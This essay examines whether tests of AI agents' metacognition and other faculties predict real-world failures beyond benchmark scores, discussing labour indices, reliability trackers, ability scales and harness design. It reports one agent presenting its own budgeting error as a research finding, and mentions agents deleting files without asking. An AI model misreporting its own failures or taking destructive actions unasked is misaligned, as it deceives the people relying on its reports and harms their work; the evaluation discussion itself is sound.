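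It isn't enough for the faculty test to correlate with success in use, because task scores may already contain the same information. Let t be the correlation between task scores and success in use, f the correlation between the faculty test and success in use, and q the correlation between the two tests. Task scores alone explain t² of the variation in success between agents. The faculty test then explains a further

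(f − tq)² / (1 − q²).

Suppose t is 0.7 and f is 0.6, so both tests look useful. If q is 0.8, adding the faculty test raises the share explained from 49% to only 49.4%, which is too little to justify the extra test. If q is 0.4, the share rises to 61%. Detecting even the larger gain with 80% probability requires a little over 30 agents, and many studies of agents compare fewer than half that number.

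### Long tasks already call on these faculties

To complete a day's freelance work, an agent almost always has to notice its own mistakes, keep track of its files and understand the brief. A long, realistic task might therefore test all four faculties at once, in the proportions the job requires.

The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard at launch and 15.8% in July 2026. Anthropic has since reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of that improvement probably came from better monitoring or a better grasp of what clients want.

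A single score for a whole project can't show which faculty needs work. Suppose a project has four independent requirements: noticing errors, staying on track, learning the client's conventions and reading the brief correctly. An agent that meets each of them 80% of the time completes 41% of projects. So does an agent that meets three of them 95% of the time and the fourth 48% of the time. If the fourth is reading the brief, the second agent may only need to ask the client more questions.

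Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried agents on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. That looks like poor error monitoring, because the agent had evidence of its own mistake and misread it.

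In the next round, Hong (2026) compared six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines 41 benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

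So benchmark scores missed a large difference between two models that a realistic test found without measuring metacognition separately. This supports the objection, but people had to grade the realistic test by hand. A shorter test would show each model pairs of reports, one its own and one written by a person, and check how often it picks the better one. If models that choose badly also do worse at the full job, the shorter test could replace some of the hand grading.

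However, weak monitoring may not explain the 17 points. One model could be better at design or writing. The single index also hides differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Developers can find such differences just by splitting up the task scores.

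Realistic tests can also rank models differently. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. The order of the two leading models depends on the kind of work, so a firm can't assume that either ranking applies to its invoices.

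### One general ability may be enough

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared about 15 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If one general ability drives all these scores, a test of metacognition would mostly measure that ability again, and q would be close to 1.

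Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the smallest number of weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture most of the variation between models. The first sum accounts for about half of that variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second is barely distinguishable from noise. Models score high on it when they are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced maths, and the five highest scorers were all Claude models.

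The large first component has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are largely unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models equally good at advanced maths.

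General progress can produce high correlations even between unrelated abilities. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of two parts: the progress that all developers had made by its release date, and something specific to that test. If the first part varies v times as much between models as the second (measured by variance), the two scores have a correlation of

v / (v + 1).

When v is 3, the correlation is 0.75, close to what Epoch AI found. Among models released in the same month, v and the correlation are both near zero. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. A firm choosing between this autumn's models needs to know how well a test separates models of similar age.

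The choice of benchmarks also limits the argument, because those with the most weight in the first component mostly cover science, maths and coding. Agreement among them can't show whether models that score higher are also better at knowing when to ask for help. For example, on HiL-Bench's database tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 did equally well when given full information but differed when they had to ask for what was missing.

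Epoch AI suggests testing the general factor with an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained on, to see whether its scores follow the rest. A private faculty test would suit this purpose well. But a low correlation with other benchmarks wouldn't prove the test useful, since a test that produced random scores would also have a q of zero. Noise is a real concern because *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analysed results for more than 4,000 models, found substantial measurement noise in leaderboard totals.

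### Accuracy and reliability

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives some evidence of how far other qualities follow accuracy. It covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that often require web searches. Besides accuracy, it reports 12 measures in four groups:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs give the same results, take similar steps and use similar amounts of computation
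- Predictability: whether the agent's confidence matches its success
- Robustness: whether it copes with faults, changes to the environment and reworded instructions
- Safety: how often it breaks constraints and how much harm that does

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models before them. The tracker doesn't yet include models released in autumn 2026.

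The published scores also allow a rough check of how closely each quality follows accuracy across the 15 agents.

| Score | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.85 |
| Safety | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.57 |
| Robustness | 0.50 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.42 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The most accurate agent got 80.0% of tasks right but had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, while an agent that got only 46.7% right had an AUROC of 0.68. Someone who wanted to check only the doubtful runs would learn more from the second agent's confidence. But with 15 agents, the true correlation between accuracy and AUROC could be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.8.

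The high figure for calibration partly follows from how the measure works. If an agent always says it is 90% confident, its calibration error is 60 points when it succeeds 30% of the time and 10 points when it succeeds 80% of the time. The error falls because the agent gets better at the tasks, even though it is no better at judging when it will succeed. That could explain why Princeton University found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models while discrimination stagnated.

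Consistency scores also need careful reading. For each task, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds. This is how the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scored 0.80. A user would care more about pass^k, which gives no credit for failing consistently.

The Princeton team has corrected some of its mistakes. An earlier formula gave a consistency score of zero to any task with mixed results, and agents had several ways to find GAIA's answers, including a file that contained them. The corrected results are good evidence that accuracy leaves out information about reliability. They don't show that this information predicts failures at a firm, because all the scores come from the same two benchmarks.

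### Do human categories fit machines?

Psychologists developed their categories by studying people, who tire, forget and can hold only a few things in mind. A language model's abilities may fall into different categories. Burnell and colleagues accept this, and think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for AI systems. These systems also already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving the world by lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

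Studies of how language models' abilities group together also disagree. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two from 2023, one that found three underlying factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found a single factor. It adds that AI systems may need different tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults.

For many purposes, the categories don't have to be right. A test that predicts whether an agent will ask about missing invoice details at work is useful whether or not that behaviour counts as metacognition. The categories matter more when an evaluator averages several tests into one score. If asking for help and stopping when stuck turn out to be unrelated in agents, a single metacognition score could hide a serious weakness in one of them.

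*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that categories adapted from psychology can predict what AI models will get right. It provides rubrics for rating how much a question requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on scales from 0 to 5 or more. The 18 include attention, metacognition, learning new concepts, and social cognition. A question about where someone will look for an object that was moved while she was away might be rated 4 for social cognition and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

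Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. They then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Making a benchmark harder therefore lowers a model's average score but shouldn't change its estimated ability.

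These profiles help explain why a model can do well on one reasoning test and badly on another. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in learning new concepts. Typical questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, require levels of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model got 90.5% right. The hard version of OlymMATH requires levels of around 4 or 5, and the model got 13.3% right.

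Zhou and colleagues also trained a program for each model to predict whether that model would get a particular question right. The program used the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. It beat strong alternatives, such as predictors based on the text of the question, and its advantage was largest on new tasks and benchmarks. Versions that used only some of the ratings did much worse. A user could apply the same method to decide which model should handle a request, or whether to send it to a person.

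This predicts more than an average task score does, which is much of what a test of a separate faculty needs to do. It also weakens the idea that one general ability is enough to explain performance, since larger models improved mostly in knowledge, while models that reason at length improved in logic, learning and social cognition.

Still, the study doesn't isolate what the four faculties contribute. Some of the predictive power comes from the knowledge scales and from two scales for how long and how unusual a question is. The learning scale was also hard to separate from the others, because questions that demanded a lot of learning usually demanded metacognition and logical reasoning too. In a preprint of the same work, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) noted that most of the benchmarks did not require social cognition.

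The questions were also text with known answers, so the study can't show whether the scales predict how an agent behaves over several hours. For example, rating how much metacognition a question needs doesn't test whether an agent would stop before deleting the only backup.

### What the harness can supply

A developer may not need a model with good metacognition if the harness, the software around the model, can do the same job. The harness can run the tests before it lets an agent finish, reload notes at the start of each session and require approval for every deletion. A weakness found in a test of the model might then never cause a failure in the product.

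Suppose model A asks about 60% of missing details in a plain harness and model B asks about 90%. In a harness with a checklist, both ask about 92%. The plain-harness test predicts a large difference between them, but a firm that uses the checklist will see none. Burnell and colleagues compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

A faculty score can predict failures in use only if it comes from the harness the firm will use. Developers who want to know what to fix can test each model in each harness. The July Remote Labor Index results don't allow that comparison because the Center for AI Safety tested newer models with stronger supporting software. Either change could explain much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%.

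A harness can easily require approval before a deletion, because software can recognise a delete command. Requiring a question whenever a request is ambiguous is harder, because something first has to notice the ambiguity. A separate model could do that, but the system as a whole would still need that ability, and someone would still have to test it.

### When failing to ask is a habit

An agent that doesn't ask for help may still be able to tell that it needs some. Developers choose when their agents should ask. OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-6 Astra as filling in routine gaps itself and asking when the answer could change the outcome. A low score on a test of asking for help might therefore reflect a product decision or a habit from training rather than a missing ability.

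The distinction between ability and propensity matters little for predicting failures. If an agent deletes a folder without asking, the owner loses the folder even if the agent was able to ask. The distinction matters much more for fixing failures, because an instruction may be enough to change a habit, as it largely was for Codex on HiL-Bench. Training can also change the behaviour, as Scale AI's experiment with Qwen showed.

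Results from tests of habits also go out of date faster. A developer can use a few lines of instructions to change how readily an agent asks questions without changing its coding scores, so an evaluator would have to repeat the test after each such change.

### Testing the prediction

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind give theoretical reasons to expect each faculty to matter, for example that a system with poor social understanding will struggle in complex dealings with people, but they write that "empirical work is still needed to demonstrate these relationships". *General scales* provides some of that evidence, but only for answers to benchmark questions. Princeton's tracker and Epoch's test on its own work both show that agents can differ in ways a single score does not show, but neither tests whether a separate measure of a faculty would have predicted failures in use.

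A direct study would test 30 or more combinations of model and harness, preferably from the same few months so that general progress doesn't inflate the correlations. Researchers would record each combination's task scores and faculty scores, then count its failures in real work over the following months. The people who judge the failures shouldn't know the scores. Finally, the researchers would check whether the faculty scores improve predictions of failure at a firm whose data wasn't used in the analysis.

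Such a study would need many real requests, because serious failures are rare. Researchers would need about 1,140 requests per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 2% failure rate and a 4% one. For 30 agents, that is more than 34,000 requests, and someone has to judge each one. Large developers probably already handle enough requests, but privacy rules may prevent anyone from reading them.

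Researchers could start with a smaller study of one agent. They would estimate the difficulty of several thousand requests and record how confident the agent was on each one, whether it asked a question, and whether it failed. If confidence predicts failure among equally difficult requests, the firm can use it to decide which invoices to check, which it can't do with the agent's average score.
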